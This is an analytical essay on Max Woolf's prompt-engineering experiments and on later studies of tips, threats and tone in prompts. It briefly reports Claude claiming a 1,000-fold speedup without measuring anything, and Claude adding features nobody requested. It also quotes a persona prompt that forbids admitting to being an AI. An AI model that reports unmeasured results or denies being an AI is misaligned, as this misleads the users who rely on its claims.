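# Max Woolf on prompt engineering as a testable skill

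## What prompt engineering is, and Woolf's early use of it (2022 to 2023)

Prompt engineering is the practice of writing and revising the instructions a person gives an AI model until its output meets stated requirements. Max Woolf, a data scientist, holds that it measurably changes what the model produces, and that tests rather than argument should settle which prompts work. Woolf (2025) describes working as a senior data scientist at the media company BuzzFeed and spending about a decade on text generation.

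Woolf had a habit of counting results before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 he estimated that 30 to 40% of the tweets he generated with OpenAI's model GPT-3 were usable as comedy, compared with 5 to 10% for its predecessor, GPT-2. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Woolf added that this still meant a failure rate of 60 to 70%, too high for a real product.

Woolf's position combines claims that need different kinds of evidence. If a prompt sets an explicit constraint, such as a limit of 30 words, anyone can check the output by counting the words. To show that promising the model a tip improves the output, a tester has to run the same prompt many times with and without the promise. Comparing two prompts cannot show whether some people prompt better than others, because that is a question about people. Woolf's early posts mostly concern constraints and promised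 tips, often both in one prompt.

### How wording changes the output

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next token based on all the text so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), so when T is near 0 the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token. The prompt is the first part of the text, so the model uses every word of it each time it computes scores.

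A footnote in Woolf (2023) gives an example of earlier text shaping later text. Woolf asked ChatGPT for the distance in miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and required both the number and the name of its last digit. When the number came first, the model returned 382 and "two". When the order was reversed, the model had to name the digit before it had written the number, and it returned "miles" and then 382.

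Chat services divide the prompt into a user message, which a person types in a given turn, and a system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole conversation, usually from an application's developer. Both reach the model as text, but companies train their models to give the system prompt more weight. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should act, "platform" rules come first and nobody can override them. Models should follow developers' instructions next, unless a platform rule forbids it, and then users' messages.

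Woolf used this division for one task at BuzzFeed, where the site's curators had thousands of articles to sort into a new scheme of categories. He put the scheme in the system prompt, with an instruction to return the best-matching category and subcategory, then sent each article's details as a user message at temperature 0. He reports that the labels were appropriate, and that constraints such as a word limit or a ban on the word "delve" tend to work better in the system prompt than in the user message. He gives no figures for either observation.

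### Why Woolf tests through the API

OpenAI adds a system prompt to what a person types into ChatGPT's website. It also chooses the temperature, and can change either between one test and the next. In the October 2025 revision of its specification, OpenAI lists system messages among the ways it may adapt its models' behaviour, and commits to openness about significant changes. When ChatGPT's answers became too flattering, the company added an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" to the hidden prompt. Someone who tried one wording on the website before that change and another after it could easily have attributed the difference in answers to the wording.

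An API, or application programming interface, lets a program send text to the model directly. It also lets the tester write the system prompt and choose the temperature, which Woolf usually sets to 0, or between 0.2 and 0.3 when he wants some variety. A script can also send the same prompt a hundred times. In December 2023, API access to ChatGPT required prepaying at least $5.

The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 showed why the control is useful. Users found that ChatGPT miscounted the b's in "blueberry", but the cause may have been the router that sent each question to either a stronger or a weaker model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the router had been broken at the time. Woolf (2025) put the question to a range of models through an API, in 274 trials with no added instructions. Most of the models scored perfectly, but the GPT-5 Chat variant still failed often, so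 the router could not be the whole explanation.

The drawback is that an API result describes the model and may not carry over to a chat app such as ChatGPT. Woolf warned in August 2024 that the same prompts would give substantially different results on free chat sites.

### Negative prompts in Stable Diffusion 2.0

In November 2022, Woolf tested prompts for Stable Diffusion, an image model from Stability AI. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which steer each step. Version 2.0 replaced the original encoder, made by OpenAI, with one called OpenCLIP. Within a day, users reported that their old prompts gave worse pictures and that adding the name of the artist Greg Rutkowski, until then a popular trick, had no effect. Some attributed this to the smaller number of sexual images in the training data, but Woolf (2022) blamed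 the new encoder. He reasoned that because it turned words into numbers differently, phrases people had discovered on the old version might well lose their effect.

The change of encoder was probably only part of the reason old prompts stopped working in version 2.0. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced that version 2.1 brought back many of them, and listed the differences as more data, more training and less restrictive filtering of the data. Both versions used OpenCLIP, so a change of encoder cannot explain why those prompts worked again in 2.1.

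Woolf replaced the old tricks with the negative prompt, a second text describing what the image generator should steer the picture away from. He tested three versions of the main prompt: plain, with phrases such as "hyper-detailed" and "8K resolution", and with a token trained on the style of the image generator Midjourney. He combined each with three negative prompts: none, the words "ugly, boring, bad anatomy", and a token he had trained on deliberately bad pictures. All nine pictures in a grid started from the same random noise, so the differences came from the prompts.

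He showed seven such grids. The negative prompts made the pictures of a hamburger and a portrait of Steve Jobs clearer and more detailed. The "hyper-detailed" phrases often made pictures worse. They spoiled an armchair in the shape of an avocado and removed Salvador Dalí's style from a forest. In the last grid, Woolf asked for Ugly Sonic, the discarded first design for the film version of the video game hedgehog, smiling with human teeth. The negative prompts removed the teeth, presumably because "ugly" and "bad anatomy" described what he wanted.

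Each grid uses a single starting point, and Woolf, who disclaimed any expertise in art, was the only judge. The grids show that negative prompts had a large effect on this model, but they are too limited to establish how often the prompts helped. Woolf concluded that "anchoring on prompt engineering strategies that worked in the past is a mistake".

### The GLaDOS chatbot

In March 2023 OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT, which let developers replace the system prompt. Woolf wrote one to make the model speak as GLaDOS, the sarcastic AI from the video game *Portal*. He struggled to make it follow a long list of rules until he added that it must follow them "or you will DIE". Woolf (2024) recalled discovering this threat by accident and wrote that the bot then "behaved flawlessly".

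Several features of the finished prompt could explain why the model complied. The sentence containing the threat also told the model to obey three instructions in every response. Those instructions, written in capitals, were to speak in a flat, terse tone, never admit to being a language model, and never refuse a question. Woolf had also revised the wording more than once. "Flawlessly" is only loosely true, because a later line told the model to refuse to talk about race or gender, and it could not obey both that line and the ban on refusals when asked about either subject.

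According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, the system prompt had little effect on this first version, which may be why Woolf needed so much emphasis. Woolf noted that a June 2023 version followed system prompts more closely.

By then, Woolf also thought that machine-learning engineers were good at prompting because they had years of practice and were pedantic, and that writers and lawyers were even more pedantic. He offered no test of these claims.

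### Structured data and the $500 tip

In December 2023 Woolf published a long tutorial on getting ChatGPT to return data that a program can use. The usual format is JSON, which stores values under named fields. A JSON schema describes the fields an answer must have and the type of each, such as a whole number for a distance. OpenAI had introduced "function calling" that June, which let developers send a schema with a request, but it did not yet force the output to match the schema. Woolf suspected that OpenAI just added the schema to the system prompt with an instruction to follow it. If so, a schema is another set of written constraints in the prompt. He found that the fields' names, descriptions and order all acted as hints.

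The hints did not always help. When Woolf asked ChatGPT for 223 times −323, it answered −72,229 every time instead of −72,029. It got the answer right when he sent the two numbers and the operator as labelled fields, but returned −71,929 when he also required the answer in labelled fields. He guessed that the combination was too much for the small model he was using.

The tutorial also recommended offering the model incentives, which had recently become popular. A programmer who posts on X as thebes had tried offering ChatGPT tips for writing code, and Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reported that the offers improved the answers. The evidence that spread online was that the answers got longer, and Woolf later objected that longer answers are not necessarily better.

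Woolf's own demonstration compared two system prompts that were identical except that one promised ChatGPT a $500 tip. He wanted a reply of five emoji. ChatGPT returned one emoji without the promise and five with it. The result is easy to check by counting, but Woolf did not say how many times he ran each prompt. Because the model picks its tokens partly by chance, it may return different numbers of emoji for the same prompt.

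In his other example, Woolf changed more than the tip. He asked ChatGPT for an efficient Python function to detect a palindrome, a text that reads the same backwards. ChatGPT wrote the common solution, which strips out punctuation, reverses the text and compares the two. He then sent the request through the API with a system prompt in which he told the model it was the top-ranked member of Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and promised it $500 for the most algorithmically efficient solution possible. The new function compared the first character with the last and worked inwards.

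Woolf had changed the persona, tip and stated goal together, so it is unclear from the example which of them mattered. The improvement was also modest. Both functions take time proportional to the length of the text, and the second no longer stripped punctuation, which Woolf partly conceded in a footnote. Later in the tutorial he got the same function, which worked inward from both ends of the text, without offering a tip. He used a schema with one field for the code and another for an optimized version of it, so an explicit request was enough in this case.

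Readers on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, disputed the emoji demonstration. One commenter, in Woolf's paraphrase, argued that there is no way to quantify how well tipping works. That objection is fair for prose, which people judge differently, but much weaker for tasks with right or wrong answers. USC Viterbi's *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (2024) describes researchers trying different tips on 11 standard classification tasks, which they could score.

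Woolf agreed with much of the objection. He had "a strong hunch" that tips work, but thought it would be very hard to prove. He also warned of confirmation bias, where someone makes a seemingly unimportant change, things suddenly work, and they credit the change. He followed up with a controlled test in February 2024.

### Hashimoto on blind prompting

Eight months before Woolf's tutorial, the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto described what such a test should involve in *Prompt Engineering vs. Blind Prompting* (2023). He used "blind prompting" for crude trial and error with little or no testing, and thought many people who claimed to do prompt engineering were doing this. He reserved the term "prompt engineering" for a procedure that included measurement, and argued that this was a real skill people could develop.

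Hashimoto's example is a calendar application that has to extract the date from a line such as "Dinner with Alice next Tuesday at Taco Bell". The developer first writes a demonstration set, a list of inputs with their correct outputs, and then several candidate prompts. Hashimoto recommends at least a dozen demonstrations. A script runs each prompt on every input, with and without a few worked examples, and records the percentage of correct answers. The developer then weighs accuracy against cost, since worked examples make every request longer and more expensive. When the application later gets a real user's entry wrong, the developer adds that entry to the demonstration set.

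The percentages in Hashimoto's table, such as 64% for one prompt without examples and 68% with them, are illustrations, not results. He also admitted that he left out citations for his practical tips on wording. His contribution is the procedure and a warning that the tests have to be repeated for each model, because a prompt's accuracy can fall even on a more powerful one. The warning agrees with Woolf's experience of Stable Diffusion.

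By Hashimoto's standard, Woolf's advice of December 2023 was close to blind prompting. Woolf told beginners to generate some output, add a rule or an incentive to fix whatever they disliked, and repeat until they liked the result. This process has no fixed set of inputs and no score, and it ends at the first success, when confirmation bias is most likely to mislead. His 2022 image grids, which used nine combinations of prompts run from the same noise, were closer to what Hashimoto wanted.

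## Testing tips and threats on ChatGPT (2024)

After the argument over his $500 tip for five emoji, Woolf wanted a task where he could measure how well ChatGPT followed an instruction over many runs. In a study he published in February 2024, he told it to write a story of exactly 200 characters, then compared the story lengths with and without a sentence in the prompt that promised a reward or threatened a penalty.

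### Stories of exactly 200 characters

Writing an exact number of characters is hard for a language model. Tokens vary in length, so the number of tokens written is a poor guide to the number of characters.

Woolf used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, then the latest version of GPT-3.5. The system prompt described the model as a world-famous writer who composes a unique story about whatever the user suggests. The user message was always "AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's, beach volleyball", a combination odd enough that the model was unlikely to have memorized a story about it. With no length limit, 100 stories averaged 1,834 characters. Woolf then generated another 100 with the added requirement that each be exactly 200 characters long. Most were close to that length, but some were longer. Stating the requirement, without any tip or threat, shortened the stories by nearly 90%, by far the largest effect in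 the study.

To score each set of stories, he used mean squared error (MSE). He took the difference between each story's length L and 200, squared it, and averaged the squares over the n stories in the set:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (L − 200)²

A story of 250 characters contributes 2,500 to the sum and one of 300 contributes 10,000, so doubling the miss quadruples the penalty. A few very long stories can therefore largely determine the score. In a set of 100, a single story of 1,000 characters adds 6,400 to the MSE, as much as if all 100 stories had missed by 80 characters.

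Woolf offered ChatGPT nine rewards and had it write 100 stories for each. The rewards were tips of $500 and $1,000, a $100,000 bonus, Taylor Swift tickets, world peace, a proud mother, true love, entry into heaven and a lifetime supply of chocolate. He also tried nine penalties because, according to prospect theory in behavioural economics, people feel a loss more than an equal gain. The penalties were fines of $500 and $1,000, a $100,000 debt, death, death in capital letters, Covid-19, a weight gain of 100 pounds, the loss of its job and the loss of all its friends.

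World peace was the most effective reward. The $500 and $100,000 offers had a lower MSE than the plain prompt, while the $1,000 tip had a higher average length because some stories were very long. The most effective fine, however, was $1,000. The death threat worked much better when written in capitals. The money results are hard to explain as the effect of an incentive, because if the promise of money made the model more careful, $1,000 should have done at least as well as $500.

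Woolf used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare each set of stories with the set from the plain prompt. For every length, the test calculates the share of stories in each set at or below that length, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, but most of Woolf's were very high.

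High p-values do not prove that the incentives did nothing. With 100 stories in each set, the largest gap has to reach about 19 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05, so the test would usually miss an incentive that helped one story in ten. The test is also least sensitive at the extremes, where the very long stories that dominate the MSE fall.

A few p-values did fall below 0.05, but Woolf refused to count them because picking out the successes from so many tests would be p-hacking. Even if none of the 18 sentences had any effect, each test would have a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The actual chance is somewhat lower because Woolf compared all 18 sets with the same 100 baseline stories. If those stories happened to be unusually long, many incentives would seem to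 work at once, so false positives tend to come in clusters. That also makes several low p-values weaker evidence than they seem.

Woolf then combined rewards with penalties. Including "none" as an option on each side gave 100 combinations, and he generated 30 stories for each. World peace had a low MSE with several penalties, and both death in capitals and the loss of friends had a low MSE with several rewards. But one story of 1,000 characters in a set of 30 adds more than 21,000 to the MSE, so a combination could rank highly just because none of its stories ran that long.

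Woolf partly dealt with this by generating 200 stories for each of the best six combinations. Their average lengths were much closer to 200, and their MSEs were low. The winning combination paired a promise of true love with a threat that all the model's friends would abandon it. Because he retested the combinations after choosing them, this is the study's best evidence that incentives work. However, he did not describe a matching run of 200 stories without an incentive.

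### Articles with GPT-4 as writer and judge

A story of the right length can still be bad, so Woolf ran a second experiment on quality. GPT-4 wrote a two-paragraph news article about kittens using language models to play beach volleyball with Taylor Swift, once for each of the 100 combinations, at temperature 0. Woolf then sent each article back to GPT-4 with a system prompt that cast the model as editor-in-chief of *The New York Times*, and asked it to answer "Yes" if the writing needed no edits and "No" otherwise.

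The API can return the probability of each token, so Woolf used the probability of "Yes", multiplied by 100, as the quality score. To rule out any other reply, he gave both tokens a very large bonus. If the bonus is equal, it cancels out, and the probability depends only on the model's original scores z for the two tokens:

P(Yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

A quality score of 95 therefore means that GPT-4 was very likely to approve the article, not that the article was nearly perfect.

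Woolf found no pattern in the grid of scores. The top score, 95, came from combining the promise of a proud mother with the threat of losing a job, though both had done poorly in the length test. The prompt with no incentive produced one of the best articles.

One article per combination is too few to rank the combinations, since a small change in wording can make the model write a quite different article. But each reward and each penalty appeared in ten articles, so a strong effect should have been visible along a row or column. Repeating the prompts at temperature 0 would have added little, because the model would have written nearly the same articles again. Testing the prompts on many subjects would have been better.

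Woolf judged the evidence on tips and threats "currently inconclusive", but added that "there's definitely a pattern". The data support only the first statement. The best candidate for a pattern is that the world peace incentive and the capitalised death threat had low MSE across the grid of story lengths. But some row always does best, and Woolf picked these out after seeing the results. Neither stood out in the articles, but that test used a different model and task, so the pattern could still be real for story lengths in GPT-3.5. Showing it would take a new test with the incentives chosen in advance. Woolf said he needed new experiments and larger samples, but he kept using such lines, including a $100 fine in a later coding experiment.

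### Larger tests of tips and threats

*Principled Instructions Are All You Need* (Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen, 2023) had already recommended promising the model a tip and using the phrase "You will be penalized", among 26 principles for prompts. Human raters judged that the principles improved GPT-4's answers by an average of 57.7% in quality and 36.4% in accuracy. But these averages cover many principles, some of which give the model extra information, such as worked examples or a hint about what to calculate. The paper's opening example has the same flaw as Woolf's palindrome example, because it combines a tip with a request for a simple explanation. Each principle was tested on only 20 questions, with one response to each.

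In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) ran the classification tests that USC Viterbi described. They tested the version of GPT-3.5 that preceded the one Woolf used, along with three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They collected 11,000 answers for each prompt. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
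|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| No tip | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 tip | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 tip | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 tip | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Tips made almost no difference to ChatGPT. They raised accuracy by up to 11 points for the smallest Llama model and lowered it by up to 8 for the largest, so a user can't assume that a tip will help.

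The study's results may also explain why people come to believe in tips. Adding a space to the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers but moved its accuracy by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, because about as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Someone who adds a tip to one question and gets a better answer may be seeing the same kind of random change.

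A year later, in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested popular claims such as Google co-founder Sergey Brin's remark that models "tend to do better if you threaten them". They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. They tried eight additions to the prompt, including tips of $1,000 and $1 trillion and threats to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt.

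Meincke and colleagues compared eight additions with the plain prompt on five models, making 40 comparisons per benchmark. They found 5 statistically significant differences on GPQA Diamond and 10 on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about 2 on each. Some of the effects were probably real, but not all were improvements. Given an email warning that the model would be shut down, the Gemini models sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. The largest gain, nearly 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, came from a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment, with a $1 billion reward. That prompt also told the model that it was an expert and should complete the task fully, so the reward may not have caused the gain.

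Meincke and colleagues also reported that accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. Chance may explain many of these swings. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference in accuracy between two batches of 25 answers to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 14 points. The study allowed nearly 12,000 comparisons between batches.

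In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues ran a similar test on 23 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They registered their plan in advance, which guards against the p-hacking that worried Woolf. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus, 20 times each. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.1% when the models were told there was no pay, and 68.6% when they were promised $0.50 per correct answer. The models had room to improve, since they solved only 25% of the sudokus with the neutral prompt.

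Belotti and colleagues argue that incentives fail because a model has no effort to adjust and always does the same computation, whatever the prompt says about pay. This claim is too strong, because a model does more computation when it writes a longer answer, and prompts change how much it writes.

### Incentives in open-ended writing

Extra effort has much more room to show in an essay than in a multiple-choice answer. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put motivating and demotivating sentences before 1,305 varied tasks for five models and had GPT-4o grade the results. Promising a $1,000 reward and threatening punishment had mixed effects, but calling the task meaningless reliably made the answers worse.

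They also found the asymmetry Woolf had looked for. In every model except Llama 3, threatening a loss of money improved the work more than promising a gain. But the threat also made the answers longer, so the grader may partly have been rewarding length. Each model also did each task only once with each sentence.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when promised an outcome they might prefer. They had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and ranked the outcomes for each model. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. A panel of other models, which did not see the promise, chose the work done for a high-ranked outcome over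 that done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 pairings of model and task showed a clear benefit.

When Zhou and Ackerman instead stressed how important it was to perform well, the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time, with a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 pairings. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a 61.2% win rate. So the models could write better, by the panel's standards, when asked directly. Length may again explain some of the gain, since stressing importance added about 17 words to essays and 66 to incident reports, and the panel tended to favour longer texts. In translation, where the original largely fixes the length, the win rate was only 61.8%.

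Woolf had speculated that threats based on harms a model is trained to avoid might force it to comply, but had declined to test them. Zhou and Ackerman tested nearly the reverse by promising that the sponsor would fund a harmful cause if the model won. Some models refused, and those that complied wrote worse than with no cause attached, winning 40.5% of comparisons.

### Politeness and rudeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% of questions correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude. The test had 50 questions, so the difference is two questions. When Dobariya and Kumar (2026) ran the same questions again, the scores were 82.2% and 82.6%.

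They also tried 570 questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. Threats lowered the accuracy of ChatGPT-5-nano from 82.4% to 71.2%, but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89.4% to 90.7%. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumar and Dobariya changed the wording of each tone and told the models to reason step by step. ChatGPT-5-nano then scored 86.9% under threat and 86.4% with a neutral prompt, and no model's accuracy varied by more than 3 points across seven tones.

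Other studies also found effects that depended on the model and task. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports that tone affected answers to some humanities questions, but that the effects largely disappeared when results were pooled across subjects. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which covers English, Hindi and Spanish, reports that the effects of politeness varied with language and model. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) puts the effect of emotional sentences on accuracy at under 2%.

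In Kumar and Dobariya's follow-up, the prompt's tone affected the length of answers much more than their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens per answer with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one. ChatGPT-4o's answers were shortest with the rude prompt, averaging 223 tokens compared with 270 for the neutral one. But the rude prompt also told the model not to "give any extra text", and that instruction, rather than the rudeness, may have shortened the answers.

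## Vague and explicit coding prompts, and the claim that prompting is dead (2025)

A program is easier to score than a story or an essay, because anyone can check its answer and time how long it takes to run. In January 2025, Woolf used a programming problem to compare vague requests for improvement with a detailed description of what he wanted. The idea came from a November 2023 craze in which people gave ChatGPT a picture and repeatedly told it to make the picture "more" serious, or more of some other quality. The pictures tended to end up looking cosmic, whatever the starting point. Woolf wondered how repeated requests of this kind would change code.

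He wrote a new problem so the model could not have memorized a solution. Given a list of 1 million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000, the program had to find the difference between the smallest and largest numbers whose digits add up to 30. He sent the problem through the API, at temperature 0, to the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Claude's first program was correct but slow. It converted each number to text, split the text into digits and added them up. On Woolf's laptop it took an average of 657 milliseconds (ms), the baseline against which he compared every later version.

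### Repeating "write better code"

Woolf then replied "write better code" four times. After the first request, Claude calculated the digit sum of every possible number in advance and looked the sums up as needed. This saves work because each number appears about ten times in the list. The second version split the list between several processes and used numpy, a library that does arithmetic on whole arrays at once. The third was slightly worse because Claude went back to converting numbers to text. The fourth used numba, a library that compiles Python functions into machine code, and ran about 100 times as fast as the original.

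By then Claude had also added what it called "enterprise-level features", including performance logging and a formatted table of results. Woolf had only wanted a faster algorithm, and decided that "better" was "far too open ended".

Willison's (2025) explanation for why such a vague request works is that the model keeps no memory between requests, so it receives a copy of the conversation each time. "Write better code" therefore amounts to "here is some code, suggest ways to improve it", and it doesn't matter that the model wrote the code itself.

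### Defining "fully optimized"

For the second conversation, Woolf wrote a system prompt that began "All code you write MUST be fully optimized." He defined fully optimized code as code that uses efficient algorithms, runs in parallel and on whole arrays where appropriate, follows the language's usual style, and contains "no extra code beyond what is absolutely necessary". The last line threatened a $100 fine. In the user message, he told Claude to plan its optimizations before writing any code.

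Claude used numba immediately, and its first program took 11.2 ms. In each of the next three messages, Woolf told Claude that its code was not fully optimized, that it had been fined $100, and that it should optimize it further. In the last message, he asked it to correct the digit sums instead.

The table shows how many times faster than the baseline each program ran. "Repaired" means Woolf had to change the code before it would run properly.

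| Program | "Write better code" | Explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 (baseline) | 59 |
| After message 1 | 2.7 | 9.1, wrong digit sums |
| After message 2 | 5.1, repaired | 65, repaired, wrong digit sums |
| After message 3 | 4.1 | 100, repaired, wrong digit sums |
| After message 4 | 100 | 95, repaired |

The three faulty programs added up each number's base-16 digits, which a computer can extract quickly. In base 16, 255 is FF, and each F stands for 15, so the programs gave 255 a digit sum of 30. For nearly any list of this kind, they would return 99,735 instead of the correct 95,931. Woolf noticed the odd method in the first faulty program and confirmed by testing that the sums were wrong. He reported confirming only the final program as correct, though the first program in the conversation used ordinary decimal arithmetic and has no obvious error.

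Woolf's rules covered speed, memory, style and length, but did not mention correct answers or tests. This omission may have contributed to the errors, but one conversation is not enough evidence to tell.

### How much the comparison shows

The first answers give the fairest comparison, because the model, problem and temperature were the same. But Woolf added a definition of "optimized", a request to plan and a threatened fine all at once, and never tested them separately. The fine is the least likely explanation for any difference, given his inconclusive study of tips and threats. He included it mainly so he could refer to it in later messages.

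Woolf also didn't mention speed in the plain prompt, so the 657 ms program was a reasonable response. A teacher might well have preferred it to the faster one. To find out whether the detailed rules were worth writing, Woolf would have needed a third conversation in which he asked only for the fastest possible program.

Both conversations reached a speedup of 100 times. The explicit one used far less code, but its program gave wrong answers. Woolf concluded that prompt engineering had improved performance "much more rapidly and consistently". The first answer supports "rapidly", but the fall from 59 to 9.1 times is hard to reconcile with "consistently". The multiples also exaggerate the later gains. Going from the baseline to 59 times saved 646 ms, while going from 59 to 100 times saved less than 5 ms more.

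Woolf may not have timed quite the same work in the two first answers. In the code he printed, the baseline function generates the million random numbers itself, while the explicit version receives a finished list. If he timed the functions as printed, part of the speedup came from skipping that step. But the next program in the vague conversation generated its numbers the same way and took about 243 ms in total, so this step accounts for at most that much of the baseline's time. Without it, the baseline would still take at least 414 ms, or 37 times as long as the explicit version.

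Both conversations missed the best shortcut, which is to look first for 3,999 and 99,930, the smallest and largest numbers in the range with a digit sum of 30, and do the full search only if either is missing. The chance that a particular number is missing from the list is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 0.000045, so both are present in all but about one list in 11,000. Woolf was surprised that Claude never tried removing duplicates. Telling a model to optimize fully does not ensure that it will, and full optimization, unlike a word limit, is hard to check.

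### The same prompt on Claude 4 Sonnet

When Woolf ran the explicit prompt again on a newer model in May 2025, the first answer changed. In *Claude 4 Sonnet vs. Primes* (2025), which uses the digit-sum problem despite its name, Claude began with numpy rather than numba. When Woolf "fined" it, it switched to ordinary Python loops, which are usually much slower than numpy for this kind of work.

That reply contained three programs. The first stopped searching as soon as it found 3,999, even if it had not yet seen the largest number, 99,930. Since either number is equally likely to come first in a random list, the program would be wrong about half the time. The version Claude labelled as production-ready did not have this fault.

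Woolf also changed the range to 500,000 and the digit sum to 37, apparently to rule out that the model had seen the published problem in training. In *Claude 4 Sonnet (temp=0) vs. Primes (not in original dataset)*, the model started with numpy and used numba only after the fine. In *Claude 4 Sonnet (temp=1) vs. Primes (not in original dataset)*, it started with a plain loop, and its response described working on whole arrays as "not applicable here". After the fine, it used both libraries and reported a speedup of about 1,000 times without measuring anything.

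Woolf published no timings for these runs, but the runs show that the rules did not reliably lead to the method behind the 59-times result, even with a newer model. The follow-up message helped in some conversations and probably did harm in another.

### The argument from average output

Woolf used the January experiment to argue that prompt engineering was becoming more important. He reasoned that language models tend to produce average output because they learn to predict the next token across huge amounts of text, and that their output becomes "more drastically average" as they get better at prediction. He argued that users who want something else have to ask for it, and that adding a little guidance or a few examples is worth the effort.

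The mathematics of training supports a more limited version of this. Training on text adjusts the model to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text. The model therefore learns what is typical after a particular piece of text, which may differ greatly from what is typical overall. A prompt that reads like a beginner's exercise makes a beginner's solution more likely, and one that mentions compiled code and parallel processing makes an expert's solution more likely.

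Better models don't necessarily produce more average work. Companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers, for example, which can move the output away from what is most common in the original training text. Woolf did not measure the trend. He could have done so by giving the plain prompt to a series of models and timing the programs, but his reruns on Claude 4 all used the explicit prompt.

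By May 2025 Woolf had a better argument, which doesn't depend on averages. He wrote that developers had tried to make prompt engineering unnecessary by training models on human feedback, but that this training had made it "even more rewarding" because the models now followed prompts more closely.

### "Prompt engineering works"

Woolf stated his position most plainly in the same post, writing that prompt engineering "works" and that professionals should use what works "even if it's silly". He said that when colleagues at BuzzFeed complained about a model's output, he told them to do more prompt engineering, and that this almost always fixed the problem. He did not say how many cases there were.

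Besides sorting articles into categories, Woolf described labelling hundreds of groups of related articles. A script sent Claude five articles from each group and asked for a title and description that fitted them all. He also built a tool to answer writers' grammar questions. Its system prompt contained BuzzFeed's entire style guide and told the model to cite the exact rules behind each answer. He reported that the citations were accurate in testing.

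Each project took an hour or two to reach a working demonstration, and longer to refine. He estimated that sorting the articles without a language model would have taken days, because someone would first have had to label examples by hand. This is evidence that language models saved him time, but weaker evidence of his skill at prompting, since he did not compare his prompts with those of a less experienced colleague.

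He also reported that models could not imitate his writing style, even with careful instructions and examples of his own posts, and produced something closer to dialogue from a Marvel film. He found it more useful to have Claude pose as a cynical Hacker News commenter and criticize a draft. For the May post, this produced the criticism that the BuzzFeed examples were too simple, and he expanded them.

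Woolf's claim about incentives in the post goes further than his evidence. He wrote that offering a model money has a "quantifiable positive impact" on both how closely it follows the prompt and how well it writes. Four months earlier he had called the effect unclear, and the post cites no new test.

### The disappearing job title

By 2025 people had been declaring prompt engineering dead for more than a year, but they meant different things. Some meant that the job was dying. According to Brainlabs' *Is AI prompt engineering already dead?*, Anthropic had attracted attention by advertising a prompt engineering post at upwards of $375,000. In March 2024, IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead* reported suspicions that many such jobs were a passing fad. The print version's title was "Don't Start a Career as an AI Prompt Engineer".

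Woolf agreed about the job title, saying it had turned out to be "a meme" because prompting had become "an expected skill for anyone seriously using LLMs" (large language models). That would explain why the separate job disappeared while the skill remained useful, although he gave no figures on hiring. Tim Cramer of the software company Red Hat told IEEE Spectrum that he expected prompt engineers to be around for quite some time because their work involved much more than asking a model questions.

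### Better models and unstated wishes

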